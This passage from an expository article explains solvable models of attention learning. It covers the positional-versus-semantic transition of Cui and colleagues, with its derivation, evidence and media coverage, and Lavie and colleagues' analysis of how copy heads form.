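For example, if $\omega = 0.3$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and a two-token sentence has teacher projections of 0.5 and −0.5, the softmax part of the teacher gives each token a weight of 0.38 on the other. The fixed table has a weight of 0.4 there, so mixing it in raises the teacher's weight to 0.384. A student with projections of 0.6 and −0.6 has a weight of 0.327. The teacher's and student's attention matrices differ by 0.057 in all four entries, so this sentence contributes $\frac{0.25}{2} \times 4 \times 0.057^2 \approx 0.0016$ to the average.

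The derivation does not depend on the softmax, so any other rule for turning projections into attention weights would give the same formula with a different function $A$. Cui uses this generality to treat attention, small feed-forward networks and denoising autoencoders as special cases of one model, which he calls the sequence multi-index model. If $Q$ has several columns, $q$ and $\theta$ become small matrices and each $m_i$ becomes a short vector. If tokens at different positions have different covariances, each squared difference is multiplied by the average variance of the token that receives the weight. The equations remain manageable as long as these covariances share principal directions.

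### How the training data determine the numbers

The formula for the test error works for any weights, trained or not. Applying it to a trained model requires the values of $q$, $\theta$ and $m$ at a minimum of the training loss. The training sentences are harder to analyze than new ones, because the learned weights depend on them and their projections are no longer Gaussian.

A way around this is to leave one sentence out of the training set. The student's weights then don't depend on that sentence, so its projections $u_i$ follow the Gaussian distribution above. Adding the sentence back changes each weight by only order $1/\sqrt d$, but these changes all line up with the sentence's own tokens, so their combined effect on its projections does not vanish as $d$ grows.

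Let $\ell(z) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}(z) - A^\star_{ij})^2$ be the loss on this sentence, and let $g_i = -\partial \ell/\partial z_i$ be the slope that drives its projections towards a better fit. The projections move from $u_i$ to

$$z_i = u_i + V g_i ,$$

where $V$ measures how far the weights give way to a single sentence. This is the condition for a minimum of

$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - u_i)^2}{2V} + \ell(z) .$$

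Training $d$ weights reduces to minimising over $L$ numbers, two in the main example. The first term of the objective keeps the projections near the values implied by the rest of the data, and the second fits them to the given sentence.

For instance, suppose that if the model were fitted without the sentence, the sentence's projections would be 0.3 and −0.3, so that each token gives the other a weight of 0.46, while the teacher gives 0.2. With $V = 4$, the projections move to 0.47 and −0.47, and the weight falls to 0.39. With $V = 1$, they move only to 0.34 and −0.34, and the weight is 0.44. In a related model, Duranthon and colleagues connect the quantities that play the role of $V$ to the curvature of the training loss. These quantities go to zero as $\alpha$ becomes large, so a single sentence barely affects its own fit when there is a lot of data.

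The last step combines all the sentences. At a minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero, which means that

$$\lambda \hat Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \sum_i g^\mu_i\, (x^\mu_i + p_i) .$$

For large $d$, the right-hand side splits into four parts. The slopes depend on the teacher's projections, so the sum has a part $a\,Q_\star$ along the teacher. If their average differs from token to token, it also has a part $b\sqrt d\,p_1$ along the positional encoding. They depend on the student's own projections too, which produces a part $-\Lambda \hat Q$ that acts like an additional penalty. What remains is noise, $c\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Solving for the weights gives

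$$\hat Q \simeq \frac{a\,Q_\star + b\sqrt d\,p_1 + c\,\xi}{\lambda + \Lambda} .$$

Substituting this into the definitions of the overlaps yields the first half of the equations:

$$\theta = \frac{a\rho}{\lambda+\Lambda}, \qquad m = \frac{b\,\|p_1\|^2}{\lambda+\Lambda}, \qquad q = \frac{a^2\rho + \sigma^2 b^2 \|p_1\|^2 + \sigma^2 c^2}{(\lambda+\Lambda)^2}, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda+\Lambda} .$$

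The second half expresses the four coefficients as averages over sentences:

$$a = \alpha\sigma^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial h^\star_i}, \qquad b = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,[g_1 - g_2], \qquad c^2 = \alpha\sigma^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\, g_i^2, \qquad \Lambda = -\alpha\sigma^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial u_i} .$$

The general equations of Cui and colleagues take this form in the main example. They are called self-consistent because the averages on the right depend on $q$, $\theta$, $m$ and $V$, which in turn depend on the averages. The dimension $d$ no longer appears (the norm of $p_1$ stays fixed as $d$ grows), and each average is over only four Gaussian numbers, the two $u_i$ and the two $h^\star_i$.

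The amount of data appears only as the factor $\alpha$. It multiplies the signal coefficients $a$ and $b$, while its square root multiplies the noise coefficient $c$. In the linear case, the same scaling gives the formula $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ directly, because the averages are constants. With attention, the averages change as the student learns, so more data can strengthen the signal by more than the factor $\alpha$ alone.

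### Message passing

Cui and colleagues derive the equations from an algorithm, generalised approximate message passing (GAMP). GAMP keeps a current guess for the weights and improves it in rounds. It projects every training sentence onto the current weights and subtracts $V$ times the slope from the previous round. The subtraction removes the sentence's influence on its own projections and so recovers an estimate of $u_i$. The algorithm then solves the small minimisation for each sentence, obtains new slopes, and combines them into new weights:

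$$\hat Q_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\lambda + \Lambda}\Big( \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \sum_{\mu, i} g_i^\mu (x_i^\mu + p_i) + \Lambda\, \hat Q_{\text{old}} \Big) .$$

For large $d$, substituting the overlaps from one round of GAMP into the right-hand sides of the self-consistent equations predicts the overlaps after the next round. This prediction is called state evolution. Solving the equations by repeated substitution, as with $m = \tanh(\beta m)$ for the magnet, is therefore equivalent to tracking GAMP's overlaps in infinite dimension.

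When the weights stop changing, $\hat Q_{\text{new}} = \hat Q_{\text{old}}$, and the two terms with $\Lambda$ cancel. The remaining equation sets the gradient of the training loss to zero. Gradient descent would stop at the same point, but it takes a different path there, and the number of GAMP rounds can't be used to tell how long it would need. The gradient is also zero at local minima and at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so the equations describe these points as well as the global minimum.

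### The replica method

A second derivation, which uses no algorithm, again treats the training loss $R(Q)$ as the energy and assigns each setting of the weights a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta R(Q)}$. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, which corresponds to zero temperature, only the weights with the lowest loss keep any probability. All the quantities of interest then follow from the average of $\ln Z$ over training sets, where $Z = \int e^{-\beta R(Q)}\, dQ$.

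Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging a power is easier, so physicists use the identity

$$\mathbb{E} \ln Z = \lim_{s \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[Z^s] - 1}{s} .$$

For a whole number $s$, the power $Z^s$ describes $s$ copies, or replicas, of the student with the same training set. The average of $Z^s$ over training sets depends on the copies only through their overlaps with one another, with the teacher and with the positional encodings. For large $d$, one set of overlaps outweighs all others, just as a single value of the magnetisation does in the magnet.

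The method then extends a formula for whole numbers of copies down to $s = 0$, a step with no general justification. It also needs an assumption about the overlaps. The simplest is replica symmetry, which assumes that every pair of different copies has the same overlap. Cui and colleagues adopt it and get the same equations as from GAMP. They note that replica symmetry holds for convex losses and for a learner who knows everything about the teacher except its weights, but is a heuristic assumption for a non-convex loss like theirs. It fails when the loss landscape has many good minima far apart, because two copies can then be in the same minimum or in different ones, so their overlaps take several values.

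### Choosing among several solutions

The sign symmetry that makes simple averaging fail also gives the equations more than one solution. If $\theta = 0$, the student's projections are unrelated to the teacher's. Flipping the sign of $h^\star$ does not change the teacher's attention, so the average that defines $a$ is zero, and $\theta$ stays at zero in the next iteration. By a similar argument, $m$ stays at zero once it is zero. Iterating from a single starting guess can therefore miss a solution.

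Cui and colleagues deal with this by solving the equations from different starting values and comparing the training losses. The loss of each solution, divided by $d$, is

$$\epsilon_{\text{train}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i,j} \big( A_{ij}(z) - A^\star_{ij}(h^\star) \big)^2 + \frac{\lambda q}{2\sigma^2} .$$

The first term resembles the test error, but $z$ here denotes the projections after the sentence has influenced the weights, whereas the test error uses projections the sentence has not influenced. The solution with the lowest training loss is the candidate for the global minimum. In practice, only two solutions need to be compared, one with $\theta = 0$ and one with $m = 0$. Cui and colleagues found no solution with a lower loss, but a numerical search cannot rule one out.

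### What simulations and proofs support

Turning this derivation into a theorem would require proving that the weights in GAMP converge, because state evolution guarantees only that the overlaps do. The weights could keep changing from round to round while $q$, $\theta$ and $m$ stay the same, and then they would never reach a point of zero gradient. Cui and colleagues assume that the weights do converge, which is known as pointwise convergence. For convex losses, mathematicians have tools to prove this, and a point of zero gradient is automatically a global minimum. For attention, those tools don't apply and a point of zero gradient need not be a global minimum, so a proof would also have to show that no weights achieve a lower loss than the best solution of the equations.

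Simulations support the testable parts of the result. Cui and colleagues trained the model by gradient descent at $\alpha = 1.5$ for ten values of $d$ from 10 to 500, with 30 runs at each size, starting from either the positional encoding or the teacher's weights. As $d$ grew, the measured $\theta$ and $m$ clustered more tightly around two points, one for each minimum, and the test error approached the predicted value for both. At $d = 1000$, the overlaps and errors agreed well with the theory over a range of $\alpha$.

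These runs are good evidence that the two predicted minima exist and have the predicted properties. They are weaker evidence that the lower one is the global minimum, because every run started close to one of the two. Gradient-based training from random starting points sometimes stopped at neither.

Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) have since proved the corresponding formula for a simpler class of models, in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*. In these models the loss may be non-convex, but each example is a single vector and affects the loss only through one projection. Gordon's inequality for Gaussian variables shows that no weights can have a loss below the predicted value. A version of GAMP reaches that value, so the bound is exact. The algorithm starts from a vector built from the teacher's weights, so it is a step in the proof and not a practical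 way to train.

The theorem requires the solution of the effective minimisation to vary smoothly enough with $u$. It also requires the replicon condition, which holds if a small change to the weights shrinks from one round of GAMP to the next. One can check this condition directly from the solution of the equations. According to Vilucchio and colleagues, the replica-symmetric formula is known to be wrong where the condition fails. Cui and colleagues had sketched the same two-part strategy as a possible route to a proof for attention.

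This theorem does not cover the attention model, because even the simplest version has two tokens and therefore two projections per example. Troiani and colleagues show how to rewrite such a model as an ordinary one with several projections, by joining the tokens of a sentence into one long vector and repeating the weight matrix in blocks. They used this to prove a formula for the lowest error that any learner could achieve, but not for the error at the minimum of a training loss. Duranthon and colleagues still relied on the replica method to calculate that second error in their own attention model, and described extending Vilucchio and colleagues' proof to several projections as a technical challenge for future work.

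Montanari and Zhou (2026) study several projections in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, but each of their examples is one Gaussian vector with a single number as its label. For a simple case with one projection, they describe a threshold in $\alpha$ above which the global optimum is unique, correlates with the teacher, and lies in a well-behaved region that efficient algorithms can reach. Below the threshold, the landscape can contain many well-separated near-optima, and replica symmetry breaks.

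For that harder regime, Montanari and Zhou prove what training and test errors a two-stage message-passing algorithm achieves. They expect that no efficient algorithm does better, and in one simulated example gradient descent came close to the same errors. The value of the global optimum is still a conjecture from the replica method. For tied attention, no one has proved that the global minimum is the one the equations predict.

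## When a model relates words by position and when by content

In the counting task of Cui and colleagues, a network must output how often each letter of a sequence occurs. The task has both a positional and a semantic solution. With sequences of 15 letters from an alphabet of 15, both solutions averaged about 99.9% accuracy on 15,000 new sequences over ten runs each.

### Two ways to count

Attention weights that depend only on position can still help a network count letters. Take the sequence A, B, B, C, A, B, and suppose every position gives a weight of 0.3 to itself and 0.14 to each of the other five. At the first position, the A's receive 0.44 in total, the B's 0.42 and the C 0.14. Each total is 0.14 times the letter's count, plus an extra 0.16 for the letter at the current position. The feed-forward part can subtract the extra and divide: (0.44 − 0.16)/0.14 = 2, the number of A's. At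 the C's position, the totals are 0.28, 0.42 and 0.30, and the same calculation gives 1. The network learned positional attention matrices of this general kind, with the largest weights on the diagonal and the rest spread evenly.

With semantic attention, the attention step does more of the counting. Suppose identical letters have a score of 2 with each other and different letters a score of 0. The C then gives 0.60 of its attention weight to its own letter, each A 0.79 and each B 0.88. The letter at the current position always stands out, and its share rises with its count, so the feed-forward part only has to convert that share into a count.

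To get the two solutions, Cui and colleagues stored letters in one half of each token vector and positions in the other, and froze some weights so that the query and key matrices read only one half. They then unfroze those weights, nudged all the weights slightly, and trained for another 100 passes over the data. The weights moved only about 0.6 in the positional case and 0.5 in the semantic one, compared with about 160 in the original training. The loss still fell a little, so the solutions may lie in flat regions near a minimum rather than at exact minima, as the researchers acknowledge.

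Which solution fits better when data are scarce, or when the task depends more on content, is a question for the solvable model.

### The same two solutions in the solved model

In the main example, with two tokens per sentence, the teacher takes a fraction $\omega$ of each attention weight from a fixed positional table and the rest from a softmax that depends on the tokens. Two solutions of the self-consistent equations matter, and they differ in the overlaps $\theta$, with the teacher's weights, and $m$, with the positional encoding:

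- The positional solution has $\theta = 0$ and $m > 0$. The student has learned nothing about which features of the tokens count.
- The semantic solution has $\theta > 0$ and $m = 0$. The student ignores the encodings and responds to roughly the same features as the teacher.

If content plays no part, a student with opposite positional encodings gives each token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-2m^2})$ on itself. This weight equals the 0.6 in the fixed table when $2m^2 = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$, which gives $m \approx 0.45$.

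That would be the right value for a teacher that used only the table. When $\omega = 0.3$, the content part of the teacher also contributes to the average. A token's score with itself is a square and can't be negative, while its score with the other token is negative half the time. With the token variance of 0.25 that Cui and colleagues use, the content softmax gives a token an average weight of about 0.557 on itself. The teacher's average self-weight is then 0.7 × 0.557 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.57. More than half of the excess over 0.5 comes from the content part, so a positional student can learn something even from a purely semantic teacher.

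The positional student misses the variation from sentence to sentence. If the teacher's projections of the two tokens are 0.8 and −0.4, the teacher gives the first token a self-weight of 0.69. If they are 0.4 and 0.8, it gives 0.50. A rule that depends only on position must give the same weight both times, and the best choice is 0.57. A semantic student with $Q = 0.9\,Q_\star$ has no access to the fixed table, but it gives 0.69 and 0.47, which is nearly right in both cases.

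Cui and colleagues describe the length of the encodings in two ways. Their general result requires the length to stay fixed as the dimension $d$ grows, but their example sets $p_1$ to a vector of $d$ ones, which has length $\sqrt d$. Taken literally, the example would make positional scores $d$ times too large. At $d = 1000$, weights that should produce a score difference of 0.4 would produce one of 400, and the softmax would put almost all the attention on one token. The two descriptions agree if $p_1$ is the vector of ones divided by $\sqrt d$, which has length 1.

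This also explains the two definitions of $m$. The main text divides $Q \cdot p_1$ by $d$, which gives a number of order 1 when $p_1$ is the vector of ones. The appendix divides by $\sqrt d$, which gives the same number when $p_1$ is rescaled to length 1.

### Where the training losses cross

Both solutions can exist for the same task and the same amount of data. Their training losses change at different rates as the sample complexity $\alpha = n/d$ increases, and for a sizeable range of $\omega$, the positional solution has the lower loss until $\alpha$ reaches a threshold $\alpha_c$, above which the semantic solution does. If the equations identify the global minimum correctly, which nobody has proved, the best-fitting weights switch from the positional mechanism to the semantic one at $\alpha_c$.

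The transition is first-order, because $\theta$ jumps from zero to a positive value while $m$ drops to zero. In the magnet with all its atoms connected, by contrast, the magnetisation grows smoothly from zero. The attention model's loss has two separate minima, and at the transition one replaces the other as the lowest, so the solution can switch between them without changing gradually.

Position may come first because, by a rough count, the positional solution has fewer unknowns. The student is given the positional encodings, so it mainly has to set one number, $m$. To reach the semantic solution, it has to find the direction of $Q_\star$, which has $d$ entries, from $\alpha d$ sentences. With 1,000 entries and $\alpha = 0.5$, it has 500 sentences, each of which reveals only two independent attention weights of the teacher.

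The threshold generally rises with $\omega$. Cui and colleagues explain that a larger $\omega$ weakens the content part of the teacher, so the student needs more data to detect it. They mapped the boundary for $\omega$ between about 0.1 and 0.5 and for $\alpha$ up to 2. At $\omega = 1$ the switch cannot occur, because the teacher no longer depends on content.

They also varied the penalty on large weights, the variance of the tokens and the fixed table. One alternative table had rows (0.3, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2), so that each token draws mostly on the other. The overall picture stayed the same, though the boundary moved. But the student cannot express a positional preference for the other token, because its weights are tied and its encodings are opposite. When the teacher's average favors the other token, the student's closest purely positional rule is an even split, so a "positional" solution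 can do little more than average the sentence.

The jump disappears when the teacher mixes position and content differently. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) considers a teacher that adds positional encodings to the tokens before its softmax, whereas the teacher of Cui and colleagues adds a positional table afterwards. With unlimited data, the global minimum then moves smoothly from semantic to positional as $\omega$ increases. The paper leaves the details and numerical experiments for future work, and the comparison varies the task rather than the amount of data. Still, it gives reason to doubt that every task with both positional and semantic content produces a sharp switch. The explanation is probably that a single attention head can express a blend inside one softmax, so the student can learn a blend too. With the table outside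 the softmax, the student can approximate only one part or the other.

### A baseline that knows only positions

A lower training loss does not say how useful the semantic mechanism is. To measure that, Cui and colleagues compare attention with their linear baseline, a 2 × 2 table of weights that converges to the teacher's average attention matrix. At $\omega = 0.3$, the learned table has about 0.57 on the diagonal and 0.43 elsewhere. Its test error is whatever the average leaves out:

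$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{L} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{Var}\big(A^\star_{ij}\big).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $L = 2$, the factor in front is 0.125. All four entries have the same variance, $0.7^2$ times the variance of the content softmax's self-weight $w$, so the error is $0.245\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$. We can estimate $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ by replacing the softmax with a straight line, $w \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{4}$, where $s = h_1^\star(h_1^\star - h_2^\star)$ is the difference between the two scores. The variance of $s$ is $3 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.19$, so $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is about 0.0117 and the error is about 0.0029.

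This is too high, because the softmax flattens out when scores are large but the straight line does not. Integrating the exact expression numerically gives a variance of 0.0080 and an error of about 0.0020. This fits Cui and colleagues' graph, where both models' errors lie roughly between 0.002 and 0.004.

Below $\alpha_c$, the baseline beats dot-product attention. Cui and colleagues describe this as remarkable, but it follows from the formula for the test error. In the positional solution $\theta$ is zero, so the student's attention weights are statistically independent of the teacher's. The average squared difference between them then splits into two parts:

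$$\epsilon_{\text{pos}} = \epsilon_{\text{lin}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{L} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}\big(A_{ij} - \mathbb{E}A^\star_{ij}\big)^2 .$$

The second part can't be negative, so positional attention can at best equal the baseline.

The two aren't equal, because $Q$ cannot respond to the encodings alone. To pick up $p_1$, the weights have to point along $p_1$, and every token also has a random component in that direction. If the encodings have length 1, the token's contribution to its projection has a standard deviation of $m/2$. A larger $m$ brings the average self-weight closer to 0.57 but also makes the self-weight fluctuate more. With unlimited data, the best compromise is $m \approx 0.29$, where the self-weight averages about 0.545 and varies by about 0.03 either way. The test error is then 0.0028.

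The same formula gives limiting errors for the other options at $\omega = 0.3$:

| Student with unlimited data | Test error |
|---|---|
| Equal weight on both tokens | 0.0044 |
| Dot-product attention, positional solution | 0.0028 |
| Linear baseline | 0.0020 |
| Dot-product attention, semantic solution | 0.00035 |

As $\alpha$ grows, the semantic solution's error would eventually fall to less than a fifth of the baseline's. For $\alpha$ up to 2, much of this advantage is missing because the student's estimate of $Q_\star$ is still very noisy. Attention overtakes the baseline at a second threshold, $\alpha_l$, which was at or above $\alpha_c$ in every setting Cui and colleagues tried. They are tempted to conclude that attention must learn the semantic mechanism before it can outperform the best positional rule.

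The thresholds must come in this order for attention at its global minimum, because the second part of the error keeps attention from doing better than the baseline as long as that minimum is positional. Their order is therefore not independent evidence for the interpretation, but it doesn't count against it either.

At $\omega = 0.3$, the semantic solution begins to fit the training sentences better than the positional one when $\alpha$ reaches $\alpha_c$. Attention's test error drops noticeably at that point, but it stays above the error of the baseline, a table of four numbers, until $\alpha$ reaches the higher threshold $\alpha_l$. Between the two thresholds, attention therefore relies on the semantic solution but still predicts new sentences worse than the table.

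### What the simulations tested

Cui and colleagues checked the theory at $d = 1000$ and $\omega = 0.3$, with 24 random instances for each value of $\alpha$. Each run took 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the full training set. They trained from two starting points, the positional encoding $p_1$ and the teacher's weights $Q_\star$, and compared the final training losses. The sign of the difference changed close to the predicted $\alpha_c$, and a map of the difference over many values of $\omega$ and $\alpha$ followed the predicted boundary. This is good evidence that the two losses cross where the theory predicts.

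The graphs of $\theta$, $m$ and the test error confirm the predicted values on each side of the transition, but they do not show a network changing its method because it received more data. The experimenters started the runs at $p_1$ when $\alpha$ was below the threshold $\alpha_c$ and at $Q_\star$ when it was above. The measured overlaps switch at $\alpha_c$ partly because they switched the starting point there.

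Starting at $Q_\star$ also requires knowing the teacher's weights, which nobody does in a real problem. The researchers acknowledge this, and an appendix reports 140 runs from random weights with $\omega = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 2$. This $\alpha$ is above the threshold, so the semantic minimum is the lower of the two. The runs used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

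At $d = 100$, some runs ended in the semantic minimum and some in the positional one. In larger dimensions, fewer runs reached the semantic minimum than the positional one, and many reached neither. Training therefore often failed to find the semantic solution even when there was enough data for it to fit best, and this seemed to happen more often in larger models, where the theory is most accurate.

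The semantic solution becomes the better one at $\alpha_c$, but a network that has settled in the positional valley can stay there. Similarly, ice is the stable state below 0 °C, but very pure water can stay liquid well below that temperature if nothing sets off the freezing. The freezing point alone therefore does not determine when a particular bottle will freeze.

Lavie and colleagues also warn, for a different model, that gradient descent may end in a local minimum. They trained several networks for each amount of data and reported the ones that reached the global minimum. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* follows the path of training and describes a region of the phase diagram where the weights at first move perpendicular to the direction of the global minima, which slows learning.

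### More data is not the same as more training

In the calculation, $\alpha$ is the size of a fixed training set divided by the dimension. Each value of $\alpha$ corresponds to a separate network, trained to the end on its own data. The transition from position to content therefore appears when comparing networks trained at different values of $\alpha$, not during the training of one network. A network with too few examples stays below the threshold however long it trains.

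A large language model sees new text at nearly every training step, so the amount of data and the training time are harder to separate. But the result would describe how such a model changes during training only if its weights always stayed at the global minimum for the text seen so far. The toy model doesn't imply this, and the runs from random starts suggest otherwise.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) does follow one network over time, and its results at first look similar. The network first learned variable assignment, and the researchers introduced addition at step 1,500. Early on, attention went mostly to syntactic tokens such as "LET", "=" and the semicolon. Later, the variables used in the calculation received more attention than the syntactic tokens, and accuracy rose quickly.

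But the horizontal axis there shows training steps, and the researchers changed the task partway through. The two kinds of attention also don't match "positional" and "semantic". A head that attends to an equals sign wherever it appears is using content, so it is semantic in Cui and colleagues' sense. The experiment may involve a related competition between mechanisms, but it doesn't test $\alpha_c$.

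### From the journal to the headline

The journal version appeared in July 2025, and a press release presented the finding as a network abruptly shifting from using the position of words to using their meaning once it has enough data. One headline writer went further and claimed that AI "truly understands language".

The press release correctly identifies the amount of data as the control variable, but "meaning" suggests far more than the model contains. The slip is easy to make because the abstract of Cui and colleagues describes semantic attention as tokens "attending to each other based on their meaning", and opens with the emergence of abilities in language models. In the equations, "meaning" stands for an overlap $\theta$ between two lists of numbers. The tokens are random vectors that refer to nothing, the sentences in the main example have two tokens each, and the vector that defines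 which features matter to the teacher is also random. A student with a large $\theta$ has learned which combination of token entries determines the correct weights. This is a real achievement for a learning algorithm and a necessary part of handling language, but a network could do it equally well with measurements of temperature and pressure.

The headline also presents a result about a loss landscape as if it were about AI systems in use. The study included no language models. Determining whether and when heads in trained language models divide into positional and semantic ones requires measurements on those models.

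Cui and colleagues acknowledge most of these caveats themselves, including the tied low-rank weights, the missing value matrix, the single head and layer, and the independent Gaussian tokens. They note that the theory holds in the limit of large dimension, although simulations at finite size come close to it. Their most serious caveat is that they analyse only the minima, so the results have limited implications for what gradient descent will do. They had to start their runs near the minima to reach them, and they consider it unclear whether any learning algorithm, in some suitable limit, would reliably find the lower minimum from a random start.

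## Learning to copy the previous word

In some attention heads of trained language models, each token attends to the one before it. Such a copy head, or previous-token head, is purely positional, so learning one doesn't involve the switch from position to content that Cui and colleagues found. The head can still appear abruptly, though. Lavie and colleagues solved a model of how it forms and found that the process depends on whether the attention step includes a softmax.

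### Half of an induction head

Text often repeats itself. If "Anna Karlsson" has appeared once on a page, "Karlsson" probably follows the next "Anna" too. An induction head makes this kind of prediction, continuing "A B … A" with "B". A single attention layer can't do this well, because the score between the second A and the B depends only on those two tokens and their positions, and B's vector doesn't record that an A came before it.

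In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, two heads worked in sequence to predict B after the second A. A copy head in the first layer adds information about each token to the vector of the next one, so B's vector includes information about A. The induction head in the second layer builds its keys from this information. The query of the second A therefore matches the key of B, and the head copies B into the prediction. Because the match only requires two tokens to be the same, the circuit worked even on repeated strings of random tokens. The copy head attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two places back.

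Larger models have many such heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes several previous-token heads and induction heads that work together in one small network. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with up to 40 layers, mostly in the first half of the network. These heads formed suddenly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) places this between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when the training loss also had a small bump and the models' use of earlier text improved sharply.

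One explanation for the sudden change is that the circuit has several parts that are of little use alone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five steps and traces the change to three interacting groups of them. The first two steps, attending to the previous token and copying its content forward, make up the copy head. Lavie and colleagues show that a copy head can also form suddenly in a network trained only on copying, so a sudden change doesn't require interaction between layers.

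### The copying task

Each training sequence in the model has $L$ tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of $V$ words. The correct output at each position is the previous token, except at the first position, where it is the last token of the sequence. For example, the input "C A B" should give "B C A".

The network has one attention head. Training adjusts the embeddings, the positional encodings, the matrix that produces the scores and an output matrix. Lavie and colleagues measure the amount of data by $P$, the number of training sequences. They don't divide $P$ by the token dimension, because they take that dimension to infinity first.

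The task directly rewards copying the previous word. A language model is trained to predict the next word, so a head that copies the previous word may help only through the induction head that uses its output. Lavie and colleagues accept this difference because it makes the calculation possible.

### From weights to an effective loss

The calculation is Bayesian, with an independent Gaussian prior on each weight. After training, the probability of each setting of the weights is proportional to its prior probability times a factor that shrinks as its squared error grows. An assumed noise level $\sigma^2$ controls how fast the factor shrinks.

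Many settings of the weights produce the same attention matrix $G$. Adding up their probabilities, or integrating out the weights, gives the probability of $G$ itself. This can be done one layer at a time. As the token dimension grows, the dot product of two token vectors settles at a value that depends only on whether the tokens are the same word and whether they stand in the same position. For linear attention, the entries of $G$ are then Gaussian with a known covariance $\Sigma$. The outputs, for a given $G$, are Gaussian too, with a covariance $K_G$. The probability of $G$ is proportional to $e^{-S(G)}$, where

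$$S(G) = \tfrac12\, y^\top (K_G + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y \;+\; \tfrac12\, G^\top \Sigma^{-1} G ,$$

apart from terms that become negligible in the limit. Here $y$ lists the correct outputs, and the last term treats $G$ as a list of its entries. Physicists call $S$ an action, but it works as an effective loss for the attention matrix. The data term on the left is low when $G$ makes the correct outputs likely. The prior term on the right is low when the scores are small. More training sequences strengthen the data term and leave the prior term alone, so with enough data the network can afford larger scores.

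$G$ still has $L^2$ entries. Every position plays the same role in the task, which suggests looking only at mixtures of two patterns:

$$G = \hat c_1\, \frac{\mathbf 1}{L} + \hat c_G\, \frac{G^\star}{\sqrt L} .$$

The order parameters $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_G$ are the coefficients of the matrices $\mathbf 1$ and $G^\star$. Every entry of $\mathbf 1$ is 1, while $G^\star$ has a 1 only in entries that pair a token with the one before it. With 25 tokens, setting $\hat c_1 = 1$ and $\hat c_G = 0$ gives each token an attention weight of 0.04. Setting $\hat c_1 = 0$ and $\hat c_G = 5$ puts all the weight on the previous token.

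The theory assumes that attention is a mixture of the two patterns, so it cannot describe a head that attends to, say, the present token. The two patterns accounted for essentially the whole attention matrix in trained softmax networks, and for more than 80% of it in linear networks once attention had moved away from zero. The theory also replaces the actual training set with an average over all possible sequences, which is accurate when the assumed noise is large compared with the network's errors.

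### Linear attention pools first and copies later

With linear attention, scores of zero give weights of zero, so the head outputs zero until it learns nonzero scores. Reversing the signs of both the attention weights and the output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged, so the action is the same at $(\hat c_1, \hat c_G)$ and $(-\hat c_1, -\hat c_G)$.

This is the same symmetry as the magnet's, and it has the same consequence. Near $\hat c_1 = 0$, the prior term adds a fixed multiple of $\hat c_1^2$, while fitting the data subtracts a multiple that grows like $P^2$. Once the subtracted multiple is larger, zero stops being a minimum and $\hat c_1$ grows continuously, which makes this a second-order transition. For $L = 25$ and $V = 5$, the formula predicts the transition at about 23 training sequences. Beyond that point, the head pools the whole sequence evenly. Its output reflects how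 often each word occurs but not where, so it can only guess the common words.

The copy part $\hat c_G$ begins to take over later, around $P = 322$ by the corresponding formula, in a crossover from pooling to copying instead of a second transition. The action contains a product of $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_G$, which pushes $\hat c_G$ slightly away from zero as soon as pooling begins. From there $\hat c_G$ can grow quickly, but its growth has no sharp starting point. Similarly, a magnet in a weak external field magnetises gradually as it cools instead of at one exact temperature.

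Lavie and colleagues put the first transition at 23 sequences in their theory section but at $P \approx 100$ in their account of the experiments. The lower number fits their measurements better. At 20 sequences the trained head still contributes nothing, and in an appendix the attention pattern first departs from zero at about 20. The next amounts they tried were 60 and 100, and they use 100 to illustrate the pooling stage. Pooling therefore probably starts just above 20 sequences and is easy to see by 100.

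### Softmax attention jumps

A softmax with equal scores already spreads attention evenly, so pooling costs nothing and there is no first transition. Adding the same number to all scores has no effect, which removes $\hat c_1$ as a separate quantity. What remains is the score advantage $s$ of the previous token over the others. If $a$ is the attention weight on the previous token, $A_j$ are all the weights in its row, and the scales of the prior are set to one, the action of Lavie and colleagues is proportional to

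$$s^2 \;-\; \frac{P}{\sigma^2 L}\,\frac{V-1}{V}\;\frac{(La)^2}{L\sum_j A_j^2 + \sigma^2 V/P} ,$$

with a factor in front of $s^2$ that is 0.96 in their setting and tends to one for long sequences. Using their noise level of $\sigma^2 = 30$, it takes these values:

| Weight on the previous token | $P = 250$ | $P = 276$ | $P = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 (even spread) | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
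| 0.057 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.117 | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| 0.189 | 0.11 | −0.25 | −0.59 |
| 0.347 | 1.28 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

With 250 sequences, a nearly even spread is the best of these options. At about 276, the action has two equally low minima with a hump between them, and the global minimum jumps from a weight of 0.06 to one of 0.19. This jump makes the transition first-order. With 300 sequences, the nearly even spread is no longer a minimum.

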